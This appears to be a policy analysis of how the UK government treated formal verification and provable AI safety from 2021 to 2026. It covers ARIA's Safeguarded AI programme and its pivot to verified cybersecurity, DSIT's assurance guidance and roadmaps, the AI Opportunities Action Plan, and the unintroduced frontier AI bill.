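The 0.66 comes mostly from delay. Dalrymple assumed that safeguarded AI yields 16.9% of the normal economic value for ten years and all of it afterwards. At a discount rate of 5.33% a year, the first ten years account for about 40.5% of the total value, which gives 0.169 × 0.405 + 0.595, or roughly 0.66. He also assumed an accident risk of 0.6% with safeguarded AI and 50% with mainstream AI.

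With these numbers, each developer does best by copying the other. If both use safeguards, neither gains by switching, and the same is true if neither does. Dalrymple hoped that a scientific consensus on the method would let developers agree on the better outcome without being forced.

The result depends heavily on the 50% figure, which Dalrymple chose as the least confident assumption, not as a forecast. By the same calculation, a developer that puts the accident risk of mainstream AI below about 34% would gain by abandoning safeguards even if its rival kept them. Someone would then have to enforce any agreement, and the plan does not specify who.

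### What ARIA asked the governance teams to do

The original plan included a "sociotechnical gate", a process in which people affected by a system would debate which risks were acceptable and decide whether to deploy it. ARIA later funded related work as technical area 1.4, inviting researchers in economics, law, politics and the social sciences to study how society could govern the technology through representative decision-making.

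ARIA chose six teams and asked them to develop deliberation procedures, legal frameworks and mathematical constructions that developers of safeguarded AI could apply directly. Markus Brill at Warwick looked at how to combine people's conflicting safety preferences into one specification. Cullen O'Keefe of the Institute for Law & AI was to work on AI that follows the law. A team from Birmingham and the CISPA research centre in Germany took up verification that protects private information. Alex Petropoulos of the Centre for Future Generations studied how organisations doing advanced AI research could use AI in their own governance.

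A regulator could use several of these results. Before it could require a proof, it would have to decide whose idea of acceptable risk the specification should contain, and companies might refuse to reveal their models. But ARIA asked the six teams to produce research and methods. It did not ask any of them to draft a British regulation or agree a form of evidence with a regulator. The brief's closest reference to rule-making was the phrase "legal frameworks", and no one able to put a framework into law had made a commitment to do so.

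### The change of course

In late November 2025, in ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained why the agency had cancelled TA2 just before applications for the £18 million closed. He said every frontier model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected, and he now thought commercial models would soon have many of the skills the £18 million was meant to develop. He had told two colleagues that he would probably reject every applicant. One of them, ARIA's chief technology officer, asked why they didn't just stop. On a call, the chief executive, Ilan Gur, agreed.

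This account mentions no minister or regulator. The decision fits the model in the government's 2021 statement, in which a programme manager could start and stop projects with only two approvals, both from inside the agency. The lack of any such mention also weakly suggests that no public body was relying on the cancelled work. Dalrymple would probably have mentioned having to warn one, although an interview for ARIA's website might leave out such a conversation.

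Nora Ammann, who had helped run the programme from the start, then replaced Dalrymple as director, and he became an adviser. In the revised plan of May 2026, Ammann moved the £18 million into the tools of TA1. More importantly for regulation, she said that a timely international consensus on the gatekeeper had become less likely, so the programme would instead try to make society more resilient to AI. This removed the main route by which Dalrymple had expected guarantees to become a shared norm.

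ARIA also dropped the planned second phase of its demonstrations (TA3), which would have covered physical systems such as grids, though it let existing projects finish and considered extending a few. It had wanted to show that releasing AI only inside guaranteed systems would be much safer than offering general chat access. That plan depended on the possibility that developers would keep high-risk AI from general release, and ARIA concluded that they had not. It turned to cybersecurity, where the need for verified tools seemed most urgent.

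Cybersecurity is also a field where proof has already worked. Ammann cites HACMS, a DARPA programme in which verified software withstood sustained attacks by expert testers on real systems, including a helicopter. Kathleen Fisher, who led HACMS, has since become ARIA's chief executive. The difficulty used to be that the labour of proving grew steeply with the size of the program. ARIA is now betting that AI can do most of that work. Dalrymple's leading idea for a first demonstration was a formally verified firewall to protect the internet connections of power grids, water systems and air traffic control.

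In 2024 the programme's main aim was to prove that an AI system would behave safely in the world. Under the new direction, most of the cybersecurity work aims to prove that a piece of software is secure, with AI helping to write the software and find the proof. That could reduce the damage an attacker can do with AI, but it does not show that any AI model is safe. If the work succeeds, a government could more easily demand proof for critical software than for frontier AI. Some of the work still concerns AI systems directly, including a project on containing AI agents, and Ammann hopes to return to physical systems and neural controllers as the tools improve.

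### The programme in late 2026

Between May and September 2026, ARIA moved Safeguarded AI from the research area Mathematics for Safe AI to Trust Everything, Everywhere, which also includes the Scaling Trust programme. The new summary in ARIA's *Funded projects* no longer mentions safety standards. The programme's stated aim is to show that fleets of AI agents can model and verify critical systems.

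By November, ARIA had committed £22 million to eight cybersecurity projects, whose targets include code on millions of Android devices. It was still accepting proposals from more teams, which would work in eight-week cycles. Each team would state which attacks its system was meant to resist and which assumptions its proofs relied on, and a separate team would try to break the system. At least eleven of the theory projects were still running in September, while others had closed.

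The programme is due to end in late 2027. In May, Ammann had not yet decided whether to open another call for applications before then. She expects the most important uses to come after the programme ends, from researchers and companies that build on the open-source tools. She also hopes working examples will change what standards writers believe is possible. Her plan does not specify who will maintain the tools once ARIA's funding ends.

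### Reading it as groundwork for regulation

A government can't sensibly demand proofs until they are affordable and regulators have a way to check them. A government that wanted to avoid repeating the MoD's row with its suppliers would begin by funding the tools, as ARIA has done. Dalrymple was explicitly interested in certificates of compliance and chose the licensing terms to suit that use. ARIA paid lawyers and social scientists to work on problems that a regulator would face. Ammann's example of a regulator accepting a company's safety case suggests that the idea survived the change of course.

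The texts support this as a description of the researchers' hopes, but they do not show the government preparing a rule. The norms Dalrymple had in mind were international, with no date or author, and Ammann has since judged a timely consensus on the gatekeeper less likely. Neither plan records a regulator promising to accept a certificate. The Government Chief Scientific Adviser's seat on the board gave Whitehall a view of the programme, but that does not amount to a policy. ARIA also abandoned the second phase of the grid and medical work, where the programme had its best chance of dealing with an existing regulator.

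### Reading it as a research bet

Parliament designed ARIA to take risks that other funders avoid, and Dalrymple wrote his plan as hypotheses that could be wrong. He expected adoption to follow from economic value and scientific agreement. When progress in AI undermined part of the plan, ARIA's staff cancelled that part within days or even hours and moved nearly a third of the budget. The Act gave ministers almost no control over that decision, though they would have wanted some if they had been preparing a rule around the work.

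The research-bet reading fits the evidence better, mainly because no public body made a commitment in either 2024 or 2026. The speed of the cancellation is weak evidence of whether anyone wanted to regulate, since ARIA's directors are supposed to change course quickly whatever a programme's purpose. The bet went beyond mathematics, though, because from the beginning Dalrymple wanted guarantees to change how the most powerful AI is used and hoped that developers around the world would agree to rely on them.

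Safeguarded AI belongs at the second level of the five-level scale, guarantees funded as research. Teams that win the cybersecurity grants agree to produce machine-checked proofs in return for research money. This resembles the fifth level, but a company that never applies to ARIA has no obligation to produce a proof.

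## Formal verification in government guidance on AI assurance

A British company that builds or buys AI is more likely to encounter formal verification in the government's guidance on AI assurance than through the research on proofs that ARIA funds. AI assurance is the work of measuring, evaluating and communicating how trustworthy an AI system is. Between 2021 and early 2024, officials named formal verification as one of several techniques. They left it out of the two papers that set the direction for the assurance industry, in November 2024 and September 2025.

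### A technique that companies could choose

In December 2021 the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI), a government unit that advised on data and AI, published *The roadmap to an effective AI assurance ecosystem*, a plan for growing an assurance industry. The roadmap mentions formal verification once, in a diagram that arranges eight mechanisms by how certain their subject matter is. Impact assessment is at the ambiguous end because it deals with effects that are still unclear. Formal verification is at the certain end, beside performance testing. CDEI did not define formal verification there and left the details to a separate guide.

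The placement is sensible, but a company must make a requirement exact before it can prove compliance, and the diagram doesn't show how to do that. CDEI also wanted regulators to set "assurable" requirements, which a company can demonstrate that it has met, but it did not propose any that would need a proof. In the foreword, Chris Philp, then the digital minister, described assurance as a "market-based complement to more formal regulation".

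In June 2023, DSIT's *Portfolio of AI assurance techniques*, an online collection of case studies, defined formal verification as establishing whether a system satisfies some requirements "using the formal methods of mathematics". A table in the portfolio lists design, development, deployment and live operation as the stages of a project at which formal verification can help, the same stages as for performance testing. It leaves out scoping, although engineers would need to start work on a specification at that stage. DSIT also warned that including a case study did not mean endorsing the technique. In April 2026, formal verification was still one of the eleven technique filters on the search page for these case studies, the UK government's *AI assurance techniques*.

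*Introduction to AI assurance* (2024) contains the UK government's fullest guidance on formal verification, which it lists among six techniques for organisations to consider. It defines the technique loosely, as one that "often" uses mathematical methods and proofs, so a check without any mathematics might qualify. Its one worked example of formal verification is a bank that has updated an AI model for assessing mortgage applications. The bank hires a consultancy, which uses formal mathematical methods to check whether the update meets key requirements and reports any errors.

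The example doesn't specify the requirements. One possibility is that if two applicants differ only in income, the one who earns more must never get the lower score. A tester can try thousands of pairs of applicants, while a proof covers every pair. In a common type of neural network, each unit adds up its weighted inputs and passes on the total if it is positive, or zero if it is not. The effect of a small rise in income is then a sum over the active paths through the network from income to score:

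change in score per unit of income = Σ (w₁ × w₂ × … × wₖ),

where the w's are the weights along one path. If the product is zero or positive for every path, the score can't fall as income rises, whichever units are active. If some products are negative, the requirement may still hold, but the verifier has to consider combinations of active units. With n units there can be up to 2ⁿ of these.

Such a proof would be useful to the bank, but it wouldn't show that the model predicts defaults accurately or treats different neighbourhoods fairly. A proof covers only the requirements that somebody wrote down, so the government went too far when it wrote that formal verification ensures that "any potential risks or errors are identified" before the system is in use.

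A separate passage on frontier AI mentions safety testing, evaluations and transparency, but not formal verification. The government therefore illustrated the technique only with a narrow model in a regulated industry, where exact requirements are easier to write. The 2021 roadmap, the portfolio and the introduction all belong on the third level of the scale, where guarantees are an optional technique that companies could ignore without penalty.

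### The market survey of November 2024

Labour was in office by the time DSIT published its next major paper, *Assuring a Responsible Future for AI* (2024). The paper repeats the party's promise of binding rules for frontier AI and adds that companies will need assurance mechanisms to demonstrate compliance, whatever the regulatory framework. DSIT missed an obvious opportunity to discuss what evidence the new law might require, and the paper does not name formal verification.

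Most of the paper is about the size of the market. DSIT estimated that 524 firms were supplying AI assurance in the UK, 84 of them specialists, and that together they contributed about £1 billion a year to the economy. In a survey of 1,347 business leaders, 98% were familiar with risk assessments and 94% with performance testing, but only 62% were familiar with bias audits and 35% with red teaming, in which people deliberately try to make a system misbehave. DSIT gave no figure for formal verification. In an interview for the same research, a developer of self-driving vehicles asked what "safe" actually means, a question that anyone writing a formal specification has to answer.

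One proposal that could have become binding was AI Management Essentials, a free self-assessment tool that DSIT was developing and hoped to build into government procurement. The MoD had already used procurement to impose a technical requirement when it made formal methods compulsory through its contracts in 1991. But the new tool covered how a company organises its work on AI, and a supplier could complete it without proving anything about a product.

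### Three routes to quality

DSIT published its *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* on 3 September 2025, having promised it by the end of 2024. The roadmap covers independent firms that check other companies' AI, and identifies four obstacles: uncertain quality, a shortage of skills, poor access to information about AI systems, and too little innovation. On quality, none of the existing certificates of competence in AI assurance came from an organisation accredited by UKAS, the national accreditation service. DSIT also cited a World Privacy Forum finding that as many as 38% of AI governance tools may use measures that could result in harm.

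Officials considered three ways to raise quality and excluded a fourth.

| Route | Who or what gets the certificate | DSIT's assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Professional certification or registration | An individual auditor or other practitioner | Most promising in the near term, but training and the profession's boundaries need work first |
| Process certification | A procedure, such as a method for bias audits | Slow and costly, and best practice is still changing |
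| Accreditation | An assurance firm | Too few suitable standards, and firms offer very different services |
| Product certification | The AI system itself | Outside the roadmap's scope |

A proof concerns the AI system, so a requirement for one would most naturally appear in product certification. DSIT described its own approach as a complement to product certification "should a regime emerge".

Under process certification, an assurance firm might also have obtained a certificate for its method of formally verifying neural networks, much as it might for a bias audit. DSIT worried that certifying a method too early would suggest a consensus that did not exist and make the method harder to update. That concern is reasonable for formal verification of AI, given how quickly ARIA had to revise its own plans.

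The roadmap mentions neither formal verification nor ARIA, whose Safeguarded AI programme had been running for well over a year by then. Both would have fitted naturally in the section on innovation, where DSIT wrote that Britain had few forums for collaborative research on AI assurance and then described earlier work: a £500,000 competition on auditing AI for bias, AISI's research, and a pilot scheme in Singapore.

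### What a certified auditor would still have to decide

Suppose the company that runs the battery controller hires a certified auditor to confirm that grid frequency will fall below 49.2 Hz no more than once in 23 years. The auditor runs the controller through 69 simulated years without a breach and approves it. Another auditor with the same certificate refuses to approve it without a proved bound, because the simulation may have missed a rare combination of faults. Both are competent and honest, but we can't tell from their qualifications which of them is right, because nobody has specified what evidence is enough.

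Older professions deal with this by separating the rules for evidence from the rules for people. DSIT named accountancy as a model in its 2024 paper. A chartered accountant audits a company's accounts against accounting standards, which set out what the accounts must contain. Without such standards, the qualification would show that the accountant could judge the accounts, but a reader would not know what the judgement meant. The UK government made the same point about AI in February 2024: "without standards we have advice, not assurance". According to the 2025 roadmap, the standards are still developing, so it is unclear what AI systems and their auditors should be held to.

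Certifying people could still help with proof, since someone has to judge the specification and the world model behind it. The required skills could include formal methods, a skill few of the MoD's suppliers had in the 1990s. But the research on auditors' skills that DSIT commissioned from the Alan Turing Institute emphasised risk, regulation, knowledge of particular sectors and wider effects on society. Technical assessors would need a deeper knowledge of complex AI systems, which might or might not include the ability to verify one.

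The roadmap's work on access to information is more directly useful. DSIT listed a model's parameters and the requirements that define the limits of its use among the things an assurance firm may need to see. A verifier of a neural network needs both, since the parameters determine what the network does and the requirements are the starting point for a specification. Companies are often reluctant to hand over such material. DSIT mentioned a pilot, by AISI, Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined, of secure computing environments where outsiders can evaluate a model without taking a copy. An outside firm might be able to run a verifier under the same arrangement.

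### The cost of Common Criteria, and its place for proof

DSIT used Common Criteria, an international scheme for evaluating the security of information technology, as evidence that certification is slow and expensive. DSIT cited a 2021 survey in which certification took six months to a year on average and many firms did not seek certification because of the cost.

Common Criteria is mainly a scheme for certifying products, though, and DSIT used it to argue against certifying the procedures of assurance firms. The same costs may not apply, because a firm could certify a procedure once and use it for many clients, whereas a manufacturer needs a separate evaluation for each product.

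The roadmap does not mention that the scheme also provides for proof. Common Criteria has seven evaluation assurance levels, and buyers can ask for a higher level where a failure would do more damage. Level 1 relies on basic functional testing. At level 6, the developer must supply a formal model of the security policy, a mathematical statement of what the product must and must not allow. At level 7, the developer must also describe the product's security functions and high-level design in mathematical notation and prove that the design correctly implements the functions. The proof does not cover the finished code, which evaluators examine and test.

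A government could copy this structure for AI. Most products would need only tests, and a buyer or regulator could ask for formal proof in a few critical uses. The survey gives an average cost for the whole scheme, and very few products reach level 7, so it is little help in estimating what the top levels would cost.

### The £11 million fund

The roadmap's main financial commitment was an £11 million AI Assurance Innovation Fund, less than a fifth of the Safeguarded AI budget. DSIT wanted the fund to support new ways of finding and reducing the risks of highly capable AI, and planned to open the first round in spring 2026. The ministerial statement to Parliament, DSIT's *Roadmap to trusted third-party AI assurance* (2025), added that the fund would focus on the government's eight industrial strategy sectors. Those include clean energy and life sciences, where ARIA was already paying teams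 to develop guarantees.

By September 2026 the fund had not selected any projects, so there were none to check for work on proof. In *One year on* (2026), the technology trade association techUK was still inviting people to discuss what the fund should prioritise "as it opens for applications".

The government had meanwhile awarded much of the work without a competition. On 21 January 2026 DSIT signed a four-year contract with the National Physical Laboratory (NPL), the UK's national measurement institute, to set up a Centre for AI Measurement. DSIT's contract notice, *Centre for AI Measurement* (2026), gives the value as £10.5 million before tax. NPL called the centre a cornerstone of the innovation fund. If the money comes from that £11 million fund, about 95% of the fund has gone to one organisation, but neither NPL nor the contract notice confirms that it does.

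Under the contract, NPL will help create testing and evaluation tools, study performance measures for highly capable AI, and help companies develop, validate and verify assurance products. Verifying these products does not imply mathematical proof. None of the contract's performance targets, which include at least three research outputs a year, concerns formal methods.

In September 2026 NPL asked for evidence on which testing problems the centre should tackle first. Crick (2026), in *Have your say on AI testing and assurance in the UK*, pointed out that users need to know the conditions of a test, the uncertainty in its result and how far that result applies elsewhere. NPL's *Centre for AI Measurement official launch*, the notice for an event on 10 November, similarly emphasises quantifying uncertainty and how systems perform in practice.

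Measurement of this kind could supply a figure that a proof lacks, such as ε in the grid example, the chance that the world model is wrong on a given day. An engineer can estimate ε by comparing the model's predictions with reality. By the rule for failure-free testing, showing with 95% confidence that ε is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 days without a mismatch. That is 82 years at one site, or 300 days at a hundred similar sites if their errors are independent. NPL has the right expertise, but neither its announcement nor the contract describes such a project.

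### The consortium of 2026

DSIT also carried out its plan to convene a group to build an assurance profession. The AI Assurance Consortium, chaired by BCS, the professional body for computing, started work in June 2026. BCS's *AI assurance leading a new profession responsibly* lists UKAS, NPL, the British Standards Institution (BSI) and the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, among the consortium's core members.

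techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (2026) sets out the work for the first year. The consortium is to write a voluntary code of ethics, describe the skills that different assurance jobs require, and map the information that assurance firms need from their clients. A certification scheme for individuals might follow, probably beginning with auditors. Nobody has asked the consortium to decide how much evidence an AI system needs, or of what kind.

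Burnham abolished DSIT the month after the launch, but the consortium carried on. In September techUK reported that all three tasks were under way but the industry still had no agreed skills framework and no professional body to set standards. In December 2021, CDEI had hoped for a thriving assurance industry within five years.

### Whether the roadmap was the place for proof

A defender of the 2025 roadmap could reply that it dealt with a market in services, that technical standards are a job for standards bodies, and that a plan for training auditors need not cover every method they might use. Britain also already has a relevant voluntary standard. BSI's *BS ISO/IEC 24029-2:2023* (2024), the British edition of an international standard, explains how to select, apply and manage formal methods for proving that a neural network is robust. A typical robustness property is that a small disturbance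 in the input, such as sensor noise, does not change the network's decision.

This explains much of the omission. DSIT had openly limited the roadmap's subject, and officials who wanted to require proofs for frontier AI would have put that requirement in the promised bill or a technical standard before putting it in a plan for a profession. The roadmap is on the first level of the scale, where guarantees are absent, but its narrow subject makes it weaker evidence about future rules than a paper on regulating powerful models would be.

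But DSIT did discuss technical standards, and it listed the areas where some already existed, including performance testing, bias audits, risk assessment and cybersecurity. The standard on formal methods would have fitted easily into that list. CDEI had included formal verification in a 2021 document with much the same purpose. Officials who expected companies to submit proofs would also have had a practical reason to mention them in 2025, because the auditors they were planning to train would have to help assess those proofs.

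## The AI Opportunities Action Plan

ARIA's chair, the technology entrepreneur Matt Clifford, wrote the AI Opportunities Action Plan, Labour's first general strategy for AI. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, commissioned it on 26 July 2024, three weeks after Labour took office. He published it on 13 January 2025 with a government response that accepted nearly all of it, and DSIT issued a progress report a year later. None of the three documents mentions provable AI safety, although several of Clifford's 50 recommendations cover subjects where it would have fitted.

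### What Kyle asked for

Kyle announced the commission in a written statement, UK Parliament's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2024). He wanted to know how the government could help the AI sector grow, spread the use of AI through the economy and improve public services. Later in the statement, he discussed the law Labour had promised on the most powerful models, but he did not include it in Clifford's work, so ministers had separated the two jobs from the start.

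The terms of reference, DSIT's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2024), keep to the same division. They list "regulatory reforms" beside data, infrastructure and procurement as ways to make AI easier to adopt. They do not cover how a company should show that its AI is safe. Clifford was to report to Kyle, and officials were to help him deal with any conflicts of interest. He had an obvious conflict because he chaired the agency that was funding Safeguarded AI.

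The finished plan, DSIT's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025), is formally an independent report, with a foreword by Kyle. Each recommendation was one adviser's proposal until ministers accepted it, so the government's response is better evidence of what it intended. Clifford stayed involved, becoming the Prime Minister's AI Opportunities Adviser, according to *UK government’s AI SWOT analysis is heavily in favour of AI opportunities* (2025), a commentary by the law firm Taylor Wessing.

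### The "asymmetric bet"

Clifford's main argument was that Britain risked much more by investing and preparing too little for AI than by doing too much, which he called an "asymmetric bet". He judged that experts, on balance, expected rapid progress to continue. If it did, a country without a stake in advanced AI might leave the important decisions to others. If progress slowed, Britain would still benefit from using existing systems.

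The plan has no figures for this, but the reasoning is easy to write down. Let p be the probability that rapid progress continues, L the loss from having invested too little if it does, and C the money wasted by investing if it doesn't. Investing is the better choice when

p × L > (1 − p) × C.

If L is four times C, investing is worthwhile whenever p is above 1 in 5. Someone can therefore be quite doubtful about AI progress and still support the investment.

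The same reasoning could support research on guarantees. If a £59 million programme had a 1% chance of preventing £10 billion of damage (the chance and the damage are invented figures), its expected benefit would be £100 million. Clifford did not make that argument. He wanted Britain to gain influence over the values, safety and governance of future AI by being home to the companies that build it. His last recommendation was a new unit, UK Sovereign AI, that would invest in such companies and make "concentrated bets" on important areas of research. The unit could have chosen verification, but his examples were AI for science and robotics.

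Later spending mostly followed the plan's priorities. By January 2026 the government had committed £2 billion to expanding public computing power and up to £500 million to the Sovereign AI Unit. The unit's maximum funding is more than eight times the budget of Safeguarded AI, but the sums cover different periods and pay for very different things, so the ratio is only a rough guide to priorities.

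ARIA appears once in the plan, in recommendation 3. Clifford proposed that "programme directors" with a lot of freedom should allocate time on public supercomputers, and he cited ARIA and DARPA, the American agency it was modelled on, as examples of how to organise these directors. He was borrowing ARIA's way of managing research and did not discuss its research there. The plan does not mention Safeguarded AI or formal verification. "Proof" occurs only in the phrase "proof of concept", and "guarantee" refers to getting computing power from allied countries.

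### Where guarantees would have fitted

Recommendation 23 is the closest the plan comes to frontier regulation. Clifford wanted the government to keep expanding AISI's research, including on "foundational safety", which he did not define and which could have included work on proof. He also thought it essential to clarify quickly how the government would regulate frontier models. He did not say what the rules should contain, but he wanted them to preserve the capability, trust and collaboration that AISI had built up. Requiring developers to prove their models safe would have been hard to reconcile with that aim in 2025, because nobody knew how to write a formal specification of harmless behaviour for a chatbot, and the developers whose cooperation AISI needed could not have complied. Allowing companies to submit a proof voluntarily would have avoided this problem.

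In recommendation 27, Clifford asked regulators to set up more sandboxes for products that bring AI into the physical world, such as drones, robots and self-driving vehicles. A sandbox is a supervised trial in which a regulator may relax some of its usual rules. Engineers can write down limits for some of these products. For example, a drone maker might prove that its software never commands a flight outside a permitted area, provided the position data are accurate, and a regulator might relax a rule in exchange. The plan does not discuss what evidence a company should bring to a sandbox.

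Recommendation 28 was that every regulator should report each year on how it had enabled AI-driven innovation and growth. The suggested measures were how long a regulator takes to issue guidance, how long it takes to decide on licences, and what resources it gives to AI. A regulator that demanded mathematical evidence would probably look worse on the two measures of speed.

More radically, Clifford suggested that if regulators still lacked the incentive to promote AI, a central body with a "higher risk tolerance" could license pilot products, override sector rules and take on liability for all the related risks. Deniston warned in a law firm's analysis, *What is the impact of the new “AI Opportunities Action Plan”*, that this could make regulators less effective at protecting people's rights.

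A body that had to pay for accidents would also have a strong reason to want a proved bound. For the electricity grid's battery controller, the proved chance that frequency falls below the limit in a given year is at most 1 in 23. If each such event cost £50 million (an invented figure) and at most one occurred a year, the body's expected bill would be no more than about £2.2 million a year, as long as the world model was right. Without a bound, the body would have to rely on an estimate from tests. Clifford's proposal makes the body liable but does not specify how it should calculate the risk.

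Recommendation 29, on assurance, comes closest to describing formal verification. Clifford wanted the government to back tools that assess whether AI systems "perform as claimed and work as intended". A formal verifier can do this if the claim is written in mathematics, but so can an ordinary test. If a company claims that its model reads 95% of a set of X-rays correctly, an assessor can run the model on the X-rays and count the correct readings. The wording also lets the company choose the claim, whereas a safety rule would have to set a limit that the company might not like. Clifford also recommended more funding for "emerging safety research and methods", partly through an AISI grant scheme. Safeguarded AI, which he knew well, would have been a natural example.

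Recommendation 43 concerns procurement, the route by which the MoD made formal methods compulsory in 1991. Clifford wanted contract terms to set standards and requirements, such as quality and performance evaluations. A department could have used such terms to ask for proof, but he also proposed "contemplation" clauses, which would oblige contractors to keep assessing and adopting newer technologies. A proof about a neural network applies only to the network that engineers verified, so a supplier would need a new proof every time it changed the model. Testers would have to repeat their work too, but they can rerun an old test set on a new model, while a proof method that worked for one network may fail on a larger one.

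### Promises and results

DSIT's *AI Opportunities Action Plan Government Response* (2025) gives a response and delivery date for each recommendation in a table. Deniston counts 48 acceptances and two partial acceptances, but 47 entries begin with "Agree", and the entry on copyright law records only that the government had launched a consultation.

DSIT published its progress report, *AI Opportunities Action Plan: One Year On*, on 29 January 2026. This table compares the two documents on the recommendations discussed above.

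| Recommendation | The government's commitment in January 2025 | Date given | Position reported in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, allocating public computing power | Set out plans as part of a compute strategy | Spring 2025 | Compute Roadmap published; no mention of programme directors |
| 23, AISI and frontier regulation | Confirm AISI's funding, consult on legislation, make AISI a statutory body | Spring 2025 | £240 million for AISI; no mention of the consultation or of statutory status |
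| 27, sandboxes | Choose priority sectors and work with their regulators | From spring 2025 | New medical and financial sandboxes; a call for evidence on one for the whole economy |
| 28, regulators' annual reports | Ask regulators with significant AI activity to report | From spring 2025 | Guidance issued to regulators; their plans and reports still to come |
| 29, assurance | Seek more money for AISI's grants and support the assurance industry | Spring 2026 | Assurance roadmap, £11 million fund and measurement centre announced |
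| 43, procurement | "Procure smartly" | Update in autumn 2025 | Faster tenders, a single contact point for companies, a commercial strategy |

DSIT accepted some recommendations but committed to less than Clifford had proposed. He recommended that the government "require all regulators" to report, while DSIT agreed only to have departments "request" reports from regulators with significant AI activities. On procurement, DSIT repeated Clifford's phrase and added nothing about contract terms. On assurance, it promised to seek funding but did not commit to building any particular tool.

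DSIT reported that the government had met its commitments on 38 of the 50 actions. That figure gives every action the same weight, although a vague commitment, such as procuring smartly, is easier to meet than a dated one, such as holding a consultation. The law firm Lewis Silkin's *AI report card update* (2026) put the success rate on regulation at only half. Work on copyright reform had not started, according to the official dashboard cited in CMS's *UK AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2026). techUK's *Delivery must now be the focus* (2026) welcomed the progress but listed regulatory uncertainty among the issues still to resolve.

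The government delivered the money for AISI, but the report does not mention the law. DSIT noted that the institute had more than 100 researchers and had tested 30 frontier models. DSIT's passage on assurance mentions global standards for "testing, verification and validation", but nothing in the passage suggests that it meant proof. DSIT also planned to explore using the £11 million fund to try out assurance methods at the government's AI Adoption Hubs, to speed up the use of AI.

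The regulators' plans began to appear later in 2026. In May, the Office of Rail and Road's *Safe AI Innovation Action Plan 2026* (2026) promised the rail industry clear expectations and assurance processes that "remain fit for purpose", without unnecessary barriers to innovation. The plan follows Clifford's approach closely and does not specify what kind of evidence a supplier would need.

The ministers' forewords to the progress report are a poor guide to priorities. In hers, Liz Kendall, then technology secretary, wrote that the government was determined to seize the opportunity of AI. In November 2026, four months after Burnham abolished her department, she wrote in *Prepare or decline* (Kendall, 2026) that AI had not so far been a top priority for government. By then, Burnham had given AI a minister who attends cabinet, Kanishka Narayan (Stanciuc, 2026, *Kanishka Narayan becomes the UK's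 first cabinet-level AI minister*).

### A plan for growth

The simplest explanation for the lack of proof requirements in Clifford's recommendations is that Kyle had asked for a plan for growth and adoption, and had announced the frontier law separately. When he presented the plan to Parliament, he said that Britain had "led the world on AI safety" and now had a responsibility to lead in seizing the opportunities (UK Parliament, *Publication of the AI Opportunities Action Plan and the Government Response*, 2025). Deniston found nothing in the plan to suggest that Labour had changed its mind about the law.

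The comparison isn't quite fair, though, because the plan has a section on regulation, safety and assurance. Clifford names one of AISI's grant schemes there, so a sentence on formal methods would have fit. His remit explains why he didn't design a standard of proof, but only partly explains why he didn't mention the research at all. It also isn't evidence that anyone was working on such a standard elsewhere. In his July 2024 statement, Kyle promised "requirements" on developers but didn't describe the evidence they would have to produce.

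### The author's other job

Clifford chaired ARIA's board when the agency launched Safeguarded AI, three months before Kyle commissioned the plan. He can't have overlooked such a large programme at his own agency. If he had thought of it as preparation for British regulation, he could easily have said so in recommendation 23 or 29. The omission suggests that he didn't see it that way, or at least didn't think the government should yet.

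There are other possible reasons. An adviser with a declared conflict of interest would be wise not to recommend his own agency's work as the basis of a regulatory standard, and officials had been told to watch for such conflicts. Praising ARIA's management style was safer because it sent the agency no money or authority. The programme was also less than a year old and had no working demonstration. A chair who valued ARIA's independence might also have preferred to keep its research out of a ministerial plan.

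The plan's authorship changes little, as a calculation with invented numbers illustrates. Suppose a government that intended to require guarantees would leave them out of a growth plan 85% of the time, and a government with no such intention would do so 97% of the time. A reader who began at even odds would be 53% confident, after the omission, that the government had no such intention. If an author who knew the research well would have left guarantees out only 70% of the time under a government that intended to require them, the reader's confidence would rise to 58%. The conflict of interest would then lower it.

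Some people in government may still have connected the programme with regulation. Clifford worked with only a small group of officials, on a subject that Kyle had deliberately kept separate from the frontier law.

The progress report is somewhat better evidence about the officials, because DSIT wrote it and had no such conflict. It mentions ARIA once, for the Encode Fellowship, a scheme to attract AI talent that the Sovereign AI Unit had helped to expand. Its passage on safety lists AISI's research papers, a study of persuasion by AI and an international project on alignment, but not ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme. Timing may partly explain the omission, since ARIA had cancelled the programme's largest planned grant only two months earlier. Still, officials who expected to rely on the research in a future rule would have had good reason to list it among the government's work on safe AI.

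## The frontier AI bill, 2024 to 2026

Kyle left the rules for frontier AI out of Clifford's plan and promised a separate law for them. That law was the obvious place to tell developers what evidence of safety the government wanted. Ministers announced it in July 2024 and promised again in January 2025 to consult on it, but Rough found that they had not introduced a bill by October 2026. The only sources on what it would have required are a few short official statements, some speeches and press reports.

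### The Conservative position

Rishi Sunak's government published the white paper *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* on 29 March 2023. It asked existing regulators to apply five principles in their own sectors: safety, security and robustness; transparency and explainability; fairness; accountability and governance; and contestability and redress. The principles had no legal force. Ministers expected to require regulators to "have due regard" to them when Parliament had time to legislate, unless monitoring showed that this was unnecessary.

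Under the safety principle, AI systems should reliably work "as intended and described". Regulators might require companies to test their systems regularly or carry out due diligence on them, and might use technical standards as a benchmark. A company could have offered a proof that its system worked as described, but no regulator had to ask for one. The white paper presented assurance techniques as a supplement to the principles, and the portfolio of these techniques that DSIT published that June included formal verification. The framework therefore reaches the third level of the scale, where guarantees are an optional technique.

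General-purpose models fitted badly into a regulatory system organised by sector. The UK government's *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2024), its response to the consultation on the white paper, illustrates why with an invented case. An accountancy firm buys a recruitment tool from a British supplier, which built it on a foreign company's model. The tool discriminates against a candidate because the model learned from biased employment records. The accountancy firm is usually liable, and sometimes the supplier, but rarely the company that trained the model. The government concluded that new duties on the few developers of the most capable models might address such risks better.

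It still didn't promise a law. Sunak had accepted at the end of the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023 that binding rules would probably be necessary, but he preferred to move quickly without them, as Lloyd (2023) reported in *Labour vows to force firms developing powerful AI to meet requirements*. Donelan then told a Commons committee not to expect an AI bill in that session, according to a UK Parliament transcript. The response of 6 February 2024 set conditions for changing course. Ministers would consider legislation only if:

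- existing safeguards were no longer adequate and they had identified a targeted remedy;
- they doubted that every relevant company would carry out its voluntary commitments effectively;
- existing legal powers could not deal with the risk;
- they were confident that compulsory measures would reduce the risk significantly without unduly dampening innovation and competition.

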